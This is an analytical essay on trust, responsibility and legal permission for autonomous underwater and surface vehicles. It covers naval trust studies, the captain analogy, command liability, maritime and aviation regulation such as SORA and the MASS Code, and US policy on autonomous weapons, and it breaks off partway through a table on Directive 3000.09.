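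Too little reliance on automation can also kill people. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019), by a US Navy lawyer, gives two examples from crewed warships during the Iran-Iraq War. The captain of USS Stark did not engage an automated defence system that might have stopped an air attack, and 37 sailors died. A year later, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's automated systems had correctly assessed the aircraft as civilian. Pyle attributes both disasters to people who failed to use or trust the information from their machines. However, neither crew was deciding whether to leave a machine unsupervised, so the cases are better evidence for heeding automated systems than for letting them operate alone.

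De Rosa and Strode's game comes closer to that choice. They ran it in three exercises with military and civilian players who had backgrounds in maritime operations and autonomy. Before playing, the players ranked cards naming factors that might affect trust. They then chose crewed and uncrewed craft for a mission as the threat grew, and reported which factors had influenced each decision.

In the card sorting, both groups ranked reliability and failure rate highest. Civilians ranked predictability third and transparency tenth, while the military players ranked them thirteenth and fourteenth. During play, however, endurance and the user's awareness of the situation influenced the most decisions, and failure rate was among the factors that mattered least.

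Part of the change comes from the study design, since endurance was not one of the trust factors in the card sorting. But system type was on both lists, and it ranked low in the sorting yet mattered more than failure rate in the game. De Rosa and Strode do not report how many people took part, and players lose nothing when a vehicle fails in a game. Still, planners under pressure may well give less weight to reliability than they say they do. That is a good reason to set an acceptable chance of loss before planning starts, as the National Oceanography Centre did for Autosub3.

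### Distrust and slow adoption

The US Navy has long regarded distrust as an obstacle to adopting autonomy. Its Naval Research Advisory Committee, asked to study autonomy in late 2011, named building trust as one of two keys to adoption. *Trust and Understandability in Autonomous and Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, a 2019 Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Adesanya and Shivashankar, still described adoption of autonomous USVs as low and examined how distrust was related to it.

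Researchers extended an existing model of trust with factors that matter to armed forces, including regulation, the risk to troops and the possibility of catastrophic failure. They then modelled adoption as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. They found a relationship between adoption and how well people can understand what the system is doing. They also pointed out that developers test whether a system works but seldom consider users' trust when designing and testing it.

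The relationship comes from a model, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that gave only some crews a boat that was easier to understand. The thesis also treats more adoption as the goal, but low adoption doesn't prove that people trust the boats too little. After the collision off California in July 2025, an officer who refused to operate near the Navy's drone boats might have trusted them exactly as much as their safety warranted. If so, an interface that made the officer comfortable without making the boats safer would have led the officer to trust them too much.

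In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 2*, McGeehan, a US Navy officer, calls for carefully planned exercises because there may be few chances to win over the officer corps, and a demonstration that fails through poor planning could put officers off. That concern is fair, but exercises planned to succeed can lead officers to trust the systems too much. McGeehan also makes a better suggestion, that commanders run the actual software in simulation until it fails and then work out why, so that they learn where to stop relying on it.

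### Two imagined missions

The Swedish study *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) shows how trust affects a long mission without contact. In its hypothetical three-week mission, a small AUV travels without human interaction from Southland to Northland, two countries in conflict, through islands, narrow straits and fishing grounds. It must stay out of a demilitarised zone and avoid interfering with neutral Eastland.

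In one version the AUV is unarmed and records ships entering and leaving a Northland harbour, then brings the information home. In the other it is armed, waits at the edge of Northland's territorial waters and may use force against designated ships.

Both versions share many difficulties. A navigation error could take the AUV into the demilitarised zone or neutral waters, and it has to avoid collisions and fishing nets with short-range sensors and nobody to ask. Tärnholm and Liwång consider the unarmed AUV unlikely to hurt anyone, so control over it mainly serves to make the mission succeed, for example by preventing it from wasting three weeks watching the wrong harbour. The armed AUV could attack the wrong ship and kill people who had nothing to do with the conflict.

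In their account, a torpedo also cannot be recalled after launch, and its users weigh the consequences beforehand. The armed AUV differs because it selects a target from information it gathers itself, and because so much time passes between launch and the use of force. The delay matters because orders go out of date. If one serious change occurs every 30 days on average, as assumed earlier, the chance of one is about 0.02 percent during a ten-minute torpedo run and 50 percent over three weeks.

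Tärnholm and Liwång conclude that people in the debate compare risks unfairly, tending to judge a new system by its worst case and a familiar, human-controlled one by its expected results. Suppose an uncrewed mission has a 0.1 percent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, for an expected harm of 1 unit, and the crewed alternative has a 5 percent chance of causing 40, for an expected harm of 2. Someone who compared the uncrewed mission's worst case of 1,000 with the crewed mission's expected harm of 2 would reject the uncrewed mission, even though its expected harm is lower.

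The comparison works only if the 0.1 percent is known. After 100 missions without harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent, so the expected harm could be as high as 30 units. Showing that the uncrewed system was no worse than the crewed one would take 1,500 missions without harm. Focusing on the worst case is therefore partly a reasonable response to a short record.

Some resistance to autonomous weapons may be moral rather than a mistake about risk. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, suggest that ships might avoid waters where these weapons operate even if an accidental attack were extremely unlikely. Such reluctance could express a belief that only humans should decide to take a life, which better reliability figures would not address.

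Tärnholm and Liwång recommend restoring the balance by using unarmed systems operationally to find out how reliable they are, while technology and regulation develop together. Their study analyses two invented cases, so it can identify difficulties but not measure how common they are. The recommendation is sound for functions that armed and unarmed versions share, such as navigation and avoiding nets, but even a thousand successful unarmed missions would provide almost no evidence of how reliably the armed version chooses targets.

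### The argument from ships' captains

Navies have faced the problem of distant subordinates before. Once a sailing ship passed over the horizon, its captain had only basic orders and a general idea of what the government wanted. Some conducted diplomacy without being able to consult anyone at home. McGeehan quotes the US admiral Caspar Goodrich, who complained that the undersea telegraph cable had turned an officer abroad into "a damned errand boy". Nelson manoeuvred his fleet at Trafalgar in 1805 with three general flag signals. In the 1991 Gulf War, US Central Command used more than 700,000 telephone calls a day.

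McGeehan argues that commanders have become addicted to this connectivity and should return to the older practice, now called mission command. They would give subordinates, human or machine, an intent and some constraints, and leave the rest to them. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Navies gave captains out of contact wide discretion, because nobody at home could decide in time.
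2. They could reasonably do so because captains had long training, understood their superiors' intent, could judge new situations and had to answer for their actions.
3. Nobody can decide in time for an autonomous vehicle out of contact either.
4. The vehicle has the same qualities as the captain, or adequate substitutes for them.
5. Navies can therefore give it wide discretion too.

History supports the first premise and the physics of seawater supports the third. The second is a fair account of why the practice was tolerable. *Mission Command* (Daniels, 2025), an article by a US Air Force officer, likewise bases delegation on trust, shared awareness and an understanding of the commander's intent. The argument depends on the fourth premise, which has to hold for each of the captain's qualities.

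Before captains were given a command, senior officers had watched them for years in storms, in port and under fire. Few vehicles have a comparable record. Defenders of autonomous vehicles can answer that simulation provides thousands of trials cheaply, and that a lesson learned by one vehicle can go to every copy. McGeehan adds that the software could learn its commander's preferences during exercises. But copies also share their mistakes. If 20 captains each have a 5 percent chance of misjudging an unfamiliar situation, on average one will get it wrong. If 20 vehicles run the same program with that chance of error, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them will get it wrong together.

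The people who operate and maintain underwater vehicles need training too. Landreth and Pfau wrote that the US Navy had no documented, formal process for providing it. Operators of small aerial drones can qualify in days, while operators of large armed ones train for years. An operator with only improvised training is poorly placed to judge how much autonomy an underwater vehicle can handle.

A captain knew what the war was for and could often guess what an admiral would want in a case the orders didn't mention. Corbett (2025), in *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes giving drones a version of this shared intent to follow when jamming cuts their link. Corbett finds that key tasks, the specific things a force must do, are the easiest part of a commander's intent to translate into instructions for a machine, but that even some of those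 translate badly.

The proposal is practical, but it weakens the analogy with captains. A drone with a list of tasks, places and limits has the kind of advance authorisation the Ethical Control group developed, which is much narrower than a captain's discretion. Defenders can reply, probably correctly, that most missions need nothing wider. But then the case for permitting the drone to act depends on its tasks being narrow and well tested, and the history of captains does not strengthen that case.

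McGeehan concedes that an autonomous system may not handle a novel or ambiguous situation as a human would, and cites the 2010 stock market "flash crash," when trading algorithms misread the situation and briefly erased $1 trillion in value. McGeehan replies that people also misjudge situations, and notes that commanders did not stop trusting crewed aircraft after the airstrike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

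The reply shows that perfection is the wrong standard, but it does not show that vehicles meet the right one. In the cable inspection example, a captain who knew that trawlers worked the area might have suspected a net that the sonar could not detect. The AUV could allow for a net only if someone had supplied that knowledge or its software could infer it. AI has improved much since McGeehan wrote in the late 2010s, and this kind of inference is the ability that further progress is most likely to supply. An owner would still have to measure that ability in the model that fits on board.

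A captain was answerable for how he used his discretion, and knew when making a decision that misusing it could lead to a court martial. A vehicle can't be answerable in this way because it has no career or liberty to lose. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, objects on these grounds to treating machines as subordinates. He argues that authority and obedience are relationships between people, and that autonomous machines "are not analogous to soldiers".

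Defenders accept this and answer that the vehicle never needed to be responsible. The Cipher Brief's *autonomy on the battlefield* holds that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. Pyle similarly holds that commanders pass on authority but not accountability. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it does not replace a captain who was on the spot and had a strong reason to be careful because they were personally answerable.

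The captain analogy supports less than its defenders want. It shows that a navy can operate without constant contact, and that insisting on detailed control may be a habit rather than a necessity. But a government that distrusted a captain could do little except keep the ship at home or replace the captain, while the owner of an AUV can also send it out with narrower orders.

### Who answers for an act nobody could stop

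The Navy's tradition of holding captains responsible also arose from operating ships beyond the horizon. Under its regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility is "absolute", and delegating a task does not reduce it. Pyle examines this tradition through the collision of USS Fitzgerald with a merchant ship near Japan in June 2017, which killed seven sailors. The captain had gone to bed, and the officer in charge of the bridge misjudged the other ship and, against procedure, did not call the captain. The Navy removed the captain from command and brought criminal charges, which it later dropped for unrelated reasons. It also removed commanders at three higher levels.

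Pyle then imagines that an automated system had made the mistake instead of an officer, and argues that the captain should still be responsible. She describes three standards that courts and governments have used for commanders whose subordinates commit crimes. These standards have very different effects once a vehicle is out of reach.

| Standard | What makes the commander liable | Effect when the vehicle is out of reach |
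|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The act itself, whatever the commander knew | The commander is liable even for an act nobody could predict |
| Abstention | Failing to understand the machine and act to prevent the crime | Liability depends on preparation before departure |
| Omission | Failing to monitor the machine and intervene | Nobody can meet the standard between contacts |

The middle standard fits best because it requires only what a commander can do. Pyle doubts that the international law on commanders will extend to machines soon, because states disagree about which standard applies. She puts more weight on administrative measures, such as removal from command, which don't require a criminal conviction.

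If a naval survey AUV surfaces on the third day of a silent mission and sinks a wooden fishing boat, the commander is only one of the people who might be responsible. Each person's responsibility should depend on what they could have learned and changed before the AUV departed.

| Person | Reason to hold them responsible |
|---|---|
| Designer | Knew that the sonar often misses wooden hulls and left this out of the manual |
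| Certifier | Accepted tests with steel hulls as evidence about wooden ones |
| Mission planner | Chose a busy fishing ground as the place to surface |
| Commander | Approved the departure despite a warning, or without asking about the risk |

Several of these could be true at once. If the designer hid the weakness, the commander who approved the mission has a good defence, because nobody can calibrate their trust using information they were denied. Pyle would also reduce the commander's share of the responsibility if a higher authority had ordered that the machine be used against the commander's advice.

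Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone involved did their job. For example, an AUV might hit a wooden boat while surfacing in a quiet area the planner had chosen. Everyone knew that the sonar misses a wooden boat on one ascent in 10,000, and the commander had reasonably accepted that risk.

One view is that responsibility has simply moved to the moment of authorisation. The commander could have kept the AUV in port on the first day, even though nobody could stop it on the third. Tärnholm and Liwång's comparison with torpedoes supports this view. So does their demand that every decision leading to a launch be traceable to someone who weighed it morally and understood the technology. The director's approvals for Autosub3 worked similarly.

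Others argue that some responsibility disappears. Sparrow and Lucas report an argument that an attack by an autonomous weapon cannot satisfy the moral rules of war, because no human will is present when it happens. They also note that the laws and customs of naval war place demands on people mainly through their roles aboard a vessel. An uncrewed vessel has nobody in those roles, but if the law treats it as a weapon rather than a vessel, the people who deploy it become responsible for its use. According to an article published by CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, the more autonomous a vessel is, the harder it is to tell whether humans intended an act or the vessel made an error.

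Pyle replies that responsibility is often difficult to trace but that investigators trace it anyway. A court can examine who wrote the program, who set its requirements and who chose to use it. This addresses cases in which someone was careless but the evidence is complicated, though not the case of the fishing boat, where an investigation could establish every fact and find no carelessness.

Separating the duty to answer for an act from blame for it makes the two views easier to reconcile. The duty to explain the collision, compensate the fishermen and change the procedure can move entirely to the people who authorised the mission, but blame does not always move with it. On the Fitzgerald, the officer on the bridge was at fault for poor seamanship. If carefully designed and tested software had made the same error, that officer's share of the blame would have disappeared rather than passed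 to the captain, who would have done nothing worse than before. Blameless accidents happen on crewed ships too, but replacing people with software turns some culpable mistakes into blameless ones.

Responsibility also continues after departure. A glider pilot who reads the latest report and lets the glider dive again has authorised the next six hours, and should answer for ignoring a fault in that report.

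How an organisation assigns blame affects how much autonomy its commanders will permit. If a commander approves 100 missions, each with an acceptable 1 percent chance of losing the vehicle, the chance of at least one loss is 63 percent. If any loss ends a career, a sensible commander will refuse missions that ought to go ahead, and so permit less autonomy than the vehicle can handle. But commanders who face no consequences for losses have little reason to read the evidence before signing, and may permit too much. A fairer inquiry would judge the approval by what the commander knew or should have found out at the time. That requires a record, made before departure, of the risk the commander accepted and the evidence for it.

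## Legal permission for civilian vehicles at sea and in the air

An owner who has accepted the risk of a mission still needs permission from a state, and sometimes from several. At sea, the owner usually has to persuade officials that an uncrewed vehicle satisfies rules written for crews. In the air, an operator can often calculate in advance how much it will have to prove.

### Ship or equipment?

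The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the main treaty on states' rights at sea, does not define "ship" or "vessel". According to Global ECCO, the international collision regulations cover any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". A USV fits that definition fairly well. An AUV works underwater and transports only its own instruments, so lawyers can argue either way. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian federal court read "vessel" broadly and held that a craft can be a vessel without a crew.

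States have not agreed on whether autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) are ships. Daiana Seabra Venancio, a researcher at UNSW, says some countries treat them as ships, some treat them as vehicles, and some exclude them altogether. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023) concludes that each state can apparently decide for itself, because it chooses what to register under its flag.

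Whether an AUV counts as a ship matters most near a coast. Ships, unlike equipment, have a right of innocent passage, so they may cross another state's territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, without asking permission. But UNCLOS requires underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show a flag during innocent passage, and a vessel that carries out research or surveys loses the right. An AUV that counted as a ship could therefore use the right to reach a work site, but not to do research or surveys there.

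Ship status also brings duties, including rules on crewing and lookouts. An owner might want its AUV to count as a ship when it crosses foreign waters but as equipment when crewing rules would apply. Officials are unlikely to accept both. Seabra Venancio proposes classifying AUVs in tiers based on their function and level of autonomy, which could let states impose fewer duties for a small survey glider than for a large vehicle that works near traffic.

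### Consent to research

A coastal state controls scientific research in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. UNCLOS requires researchers to apply at least six months ahead, giving the project's aims, methods, area and dates. The state should normally agree, and its silence can count as consent, but it may refuse research that bears directly on natural resources. The application must describe both vessels and equipment, so whether an AUV is classified as a vessel or as equipment matters less here than it does for passage.

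Applying for permission is harder if the owner cannot say exactly where the vehicle will go. Suppose a glider is working 30 km outside a state's EEZ when a current of half a metre per second starts pushing it towards the boundary. If the glider cannot make headway against the current, it will cross in about 17 hours, which is far too little time for a new application. The owner therefore has to either apply before departure to every state whose waters the glider might enter, or order the glider to stay far enough from the boundary to allow for drift.

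Pastra, Johansson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts from research, industry, government and other organisations for *The use of emerging autonomous technologies for ocean monitoring*. The experts said that the EEZ rules suit research from ships and that some countries control AUVs much more strictly than others. The interviews are good evidence of the difficulties researchers encounter, but they do not measure how often states refuse consent.

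The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a UN body, has guidelines for Argo, a programme with thousands of drifting instruments that measure the ocean. When a float released on the high seas may drift into a state's exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the guidelines rely mainly on notifying that state in advance. Extending this arrangement to gliders would save months of paperwork, but a coastal state could reasonably object that a glider's pilot can steer it into the EEZ.

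### The duty to keep a lookout

Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Global ECCO argues that a remote operator could satisfy the rule by using radar to see and speakers to hear. But courts would hold that operator to the same standard as a sailor on the bridge, and they have warned against relying too much on technology.

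A lookout ashore can watch only while the link works. A USV moving at 10 knots travels 18.5 km during an hour without contact. Its owner must either show that the onboard software can keep a lookout on its own or make the boat stop when contact is lost, though a stopped boat can still drift into traffic.

The rule matters to an AUV mainly during ascent, when the vehicle may have to detect a quiet wooden boat by sonar. A sensible rule for AUVs would focus on surfacing, but the collision regulations do not set different requirements for different depths.

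### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. IMO scheduled work on a trial phase for December 2026. It expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. On the panel Zoldi reported on, lawyers and companies warned that such timetables slip.

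The code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), permits a ship to sail without a crew as long as a human is in charge. Every ship must have one master at a time, who may work from a remote operations centre ashore. If anyone is on board, the master must be on board too. The master approves the voyage plan, receives alerts and must have the means to intervene when necessary. The centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates, and a state may have to review its approval if an operator takes on a second ship.

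The code requires planning for a lost link. The connection must survive any single fault, and the ship must monitor the connection's quality. If the ship can no longer stay within its operational envelope, it enters a fallback state defined and assessed in advance. Depending on the risk, it may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. A contingency plan applies if the fallback fails. If the control centre's security is compromised, the ship must disconnect from that centre and either enter a fallback state or accept control from elsewhere.

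The code's operational envelope describes a ship's capabilities and limitations, including its area of operation, the traffic there and the radio coverage. The envelope mainly describes what the ship can do, and the certificate gives permission to do it. The certificate lapses if an owner moves the ship to another country's flag, even though the ship's capability has not changed. Major software changes require a new survey.

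The code does not mention underwater vehicles, but its scope excludes them. It covers surface cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which generally means ships of at least 500 gross tonnage. That is an enclosed volume of about 1,900 cubic metres, whereas a 500 kg AUV displaces about half a cubic metre. IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller autonomous ships "as far as practicable". This could help owners of USVs, but the code is still written for surface ships.

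A government could not apply the surface-ship code to AUVs just by widening its scope, because the code expects the people responsible for a ship to be "always" able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions. A glider that makes contact every six hours would fail that test most of the time, even when working properly. A code for underwater vehicles would have to treat scheduled periods without contact as normal operation and require most of the safety evidence before departure.

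Private standards are arriving sooner for small surface craft. Schuler (2026), in *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*, reported on 2 December that the American Bureau of Shipping had published dedicated requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The bureau is a classification society, which checks ships against technical rules. Its certificate can give a regulator or insurer evidence about a boat, but only a state can grant legal permission.

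### Three national answers

France has created a separate legal category for maritime drones, which a 2021 ordinance defines as surface or underwater craft, operated remotely or by their own systems, with no people or cargo on board and a gross tonnage below 100. A decree of May 2024 put the scheme into effect. An owner who wants to use the French flag has to show the maritime administration that the craft fits the category and register it. The owner of an AUV therefore does not have to argue in France over whether it is a ship, but another country can still classify the same AUV differently when it arrives there.

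Global ECCO quotes the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) as saying that uncrewed vessels in Australia come under the same framework as other vessels, including the standards for surveys and crewing. An operator must therefore either satisfy AMSA that its vessel meets those standards or obtain special permission.

The reef researchers mentioned earlier ran into this problem when they could not get a permit for an alternative to dangerous dives. *Undersea drone development stymied by regulatory gaps* reports that David Mead, a director at the Australian Institute of Marine Science, told a Senate hearing that the controls generally did not allow autonomous marine systems. The institute was working with AMSA on a way to certify these systems as "trusted" or "safe-to-use", and had opened a test range near Townsville where developers could gather evidence.

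AMSA's first permit for a "swarm", a group of vessels that one operator directs together, was for a naval exercise. An exercise has a fixed place and end date, which probably makes it easier to approve than years of routine reef surveys. A regulator who considers only the dangers of a new vehicle will miss part of its benefit. If the vehicle replaces dives in dangerous water, a fair assessment compares the risk it creates with the risk to the divers.

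The United Kingdom has let operators prove that technology can do a crew's job. Before the Maritime and Coastguard Agency had its own code for autonomous vessels, the survey company Fugro went through what Zoldi calls a "novel compliance" process. It had to convince the agency that all-round cameras, night vision and live video to trained operators were as good as a lookout on deck. The test is demanding but fair, because it concerns how well the lookout is kept rather than where it is kept from. It suits vehicles that are out of contact less well, because the proof depends on live video.

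| State | What the operator must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| France | The craft fits the category of maritime drone | Maritime administration |
| Australia | The vessel meets the ordinary standards or merits special permission | AMSA |
| United Kingdom, before its own code | Technology and shore staff do the crew's job equally well | Maritime and Coastguard Agency |

None of these permissions transfers easily from one country to another. Fugro has had to seek permission again in places such as Norway, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, because most states still lack a code for autonomous vessels. A large company can accept this as routine, but a university with one AUV may give up on a foreign survey.

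### How SORA calculates permission to fly

Aviation regulators have a more systematic method. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which authorities in Europe use to decide what a drone operator must prove. The assessment produces a requirement for one kind of flight in one kind of place, so it rates the operation as well as the aircraft.

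Suppose a utility wants to inspect 30 km of power line with a drone that has a 2.5-metre wingspan and a top speed of 30 metres per second. The drone will fly beyond the pilot's sight, 100 metres above farmland with up to 40 inhabitants per square kilometre, in uncontrolled airspace far from any airport. Under version 2.5 of SORA, published in 2024, the assessment goes as follows.

The operator looks up the drone's ground risk class using its size, its speed and the highest population density along the route. A drone of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second gets a class of 4 over areas with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in density adds one class. The operator can lower the class by reducing the danger. For example, if the utility fits a parachute and shows that it prevents about 90 percent of the harm from a crash, the class falls to 3.

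**Air risk** is the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. It is rated from ARC-a, where an encounter is very unlikely, to ARC-d, which includes busy airspace around major airports. Low flight over countryside in uncontrolled airspace is ARC-b. At that level, the operator needs a way to detect roughly half of the aircraft that could come into conflict with the drone, and to avoid them.

**Assurance level.** The two results together give the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI.

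| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The power line flight is at SAIL II. A flight with a class above 7 is too dangerous for the method, and the aircraft would need certification more like that of a crewed aircraft.

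The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and the drone's design. At low robustness, the operator's own declaration that it meets an objective is generally enough. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness requires an independent check. At SAIL II, most objectives are optional or require only low robustness. The operator must also show that the drone will stay inside its planned area, with stricter proof if many people live next to that area. It then sends the whole file to the aviation authority.

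Behind the classes is a multiplication:

deaths per flight hour = loss-of-control rate × people in the crash area × chance that a person hit is killed

SAIL II corresponds to at most one loss of control per 100 flight hours. If a crash endangers 65 square metres, a density of 40 people per square kilometre puts 0.0026 people in that area on average. If a crash would kill anyone there when the aircraft has no parachute, and a parachute cuts that chance to 10 percent, the expected rate with a parachute is 0.01 × 0.0026 × 0.1, or 2.6 deaths per million flight hours. JARUS aims for about one per million, and classes that move in tenfold steps can't be expected to get much closer.

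The operator can also use the method to see how the result would change if the line passed over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre. The ground risk class would start at 6, fall to 5 with the parachute and put the flight at SAIL IV, which corresponds to one loss of control per 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through flight hours alone would take 30,000 hours without a loss, compared with 300 for SAIL II. The utility could save a lot of work by inspecting the town's section of the line some other way.

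A calculation like this can seem more precise than it is. A population map based on where people live may leave out the crowd at a festival in a field, and the factor of 90 percent for the parachute depends on tests. But an official and an operator who disagree can at least identify which number they disagree about. The Australian reef researchers had no comparable way to find out how far they were from a permit.

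### The delayed American rule

The United States still approves most drone flights beyond the pilot's sight case by case. Part 108, a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, would let qualified operators fly routinely without what CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* calls "case-specific waivers". Operators would apply to the FAA for either a permit, which is quicker to get but more limited, or a certificate, which covers larger or riskier operations. They would have to provide training programmes, detailed records and cybersecurity measures, among other things (DLA Piper, 2025). Certain staff would also need a security check by the Transportation Security Administration.

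The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress had set a deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed it, and the rule was still under review the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

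DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over who gives way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. Exceptions include aircraft near airports and those over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the rule in January 2026. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

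This provision would let drones that can detect only aircraft with transmitters fly in more places, without improving their ability to detect other aircraft. It would instead make the pilots of aircraft without transmitters responsible for avoiding the drones. A drone a metre or two across is hard to spot from a cockpit, so a pilot could have a duty to yield to something they never see. This weakens the supporters' case, even though transmitters are available and a small drone has trouble detecting an aircraft without one. The FAA would do better to require transmitters where drones fly routinely, or better detection on the drones, than to rely on such a duty.

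### Could a similar method work under water?

The MASS Code already requires a risk assessment and refers applicants to methods such as STPA, which is used to find unsafe interactions between people and machines. But it sets only a general standard, the safety of a conventional ship, and leaves the applicant and the state to agree on anything more specific. SORA goes further by using a few measurements to determine what an applicant must prove. Regulators would need comparable measurements to do the same for AUVs.

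| Input | Where it could come from | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's mass, size and speed | Manufacturer | Good |
| Large ships nearby | Position broadcasts | Good |
| Small boats, nets and divers nearby | Local surveys, fishing records | Patchy |
| Submarines and other AUVs nearby | Navies and owners | Mostly secret or missing |
| How often the vehicle fails or disappears | Owners' logs | Few and mostly private |

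The first input favours AUVs. A 500 kg vehicle moving at 5 knots has about 1,650 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a fifth as much as a 25 kg drone flying at 25 metres per second. It could still injure a swimmer or damage a small boat, but it is unlikely to sink a cargo ship. An AUV at depth is also away from most people, like a drone over an empty field. Most of the danger to others therefore comes from the ascent and the time at the surface, so a method for AUVs should rate each leg of the mission separately.

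Traffic is the harder input to estimate. Large ships must carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position, and analysts can use the broadcasts to map traffic density. The international requirement covers passenger ships, other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. Many fishing boats are below those limits.

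A rough calculation shows how much boats missing from AIS could raise the risk of collision. Suppose an AUV spends 10 minutes at the surface where AIS shows one ship per 50 square kilometres. A ship at 10 knots covers about 3.1 km in that time, and if it would hit anything within a strip 10 metres wide, it sweeps 0.031 square kilometres. The expected number of collisions is 0.031/50, or about 0.0006 per surfacing, if neither side takes avoiding action. With four surfacings a day, the chance of at least one collision in a month is 7 percent. If there are five times as many vessels as AIS shows, and the same assumptions apply to the missing ones, the chance rises to 31 percent.

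Real collisions should be rarer because crews and sonar will prevent some. But the factor of five is most of a full SORA step, and the regulator could not find it by studying the AIS map more carefully. A coastal state could measure it with radar, aerial photographs or interviews in fishing ports. It would make sense to start with a few popular survey areas.

Data on failure rates are also scarce. Zoldi reports an industry estimate that only a few dozen fully autonomous commercial underwater vehicles exist worldwide. Suppose there are 36 and each works 1,000 hours a year, or 36,000 hours in total. If owners pooled their records and reported no dangerous failures, they could show within a year that the rate was below one in 10,000 hours, the figure for SAIL IV. Showing a rate below one in a million hours would take 83 years. Pooling also assumes that the vehicles are similar, which is doubtful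 because Hydroid's AUVs and the early Seagliders had very different loss records.

These gaps rule out a full copy of SORA for now, but a regulator could still use a simpler version for low-risk missions. Even without precise traffic data, it can conclude that a small AUV surveying at 3,000 metres, far from shipping lanes, endangers almost nobody while it stays down. It could permit the deep part of the mission on modest evidence and ask for more about the ascent, such as a surfacing area with little traffic and proof that the AUV listens for vessels before it comes up. For harbours and fishing grounds, where the missing data matter most, it should keep deciding case by case until vessel traffic has been measured.

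An AUV with a good score would still need another country's agreement to enter its waters. SORA measures danger to people, but a coastal state may refuse a survey because it wants to keep its seabed data secret or distrusts the country that sent the vehicle. Making the AUV safer would not remove either objection.

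## Permission to use force without a link

A survey vehicle out of contact may hurt someone by accident, but an armed vehicle is built to do harm. The people responsible for it must also decide which choices about using force it may make when nobody can check them. The United States has had a public policy on such choices, Directive 3000.09, since 2012.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It is operator-supervised if the operator can still stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

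These definitions depend on who chooses the target, not on how the vehicle navigates. A vehicle that navigates by itself for three weeks is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target before departure. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, however independently they operate.

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, cites a 2016 US statement to the UN that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

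Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when it was revised in 2023, has stressed that it bans no type of weapon and does not require a human in the loop. The text confirms both points. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what a weapon may act. The directive does require testing, training and a legal review, and most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

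The strongest argument for this approach is that it fits the permission to the weapon. An approval covers particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, and a substantial change in any of them can require a new review. Approval for the open ocean would therefore not automatically cover a busy strait, whereas a flat ban or a blanket permission would treat the two alike.

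The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting only equipment
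- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

A submerged vehicle could qualify for some of these exemptions without a link.

| What the submerged vehicle does | Does it fit the definition out of contact? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
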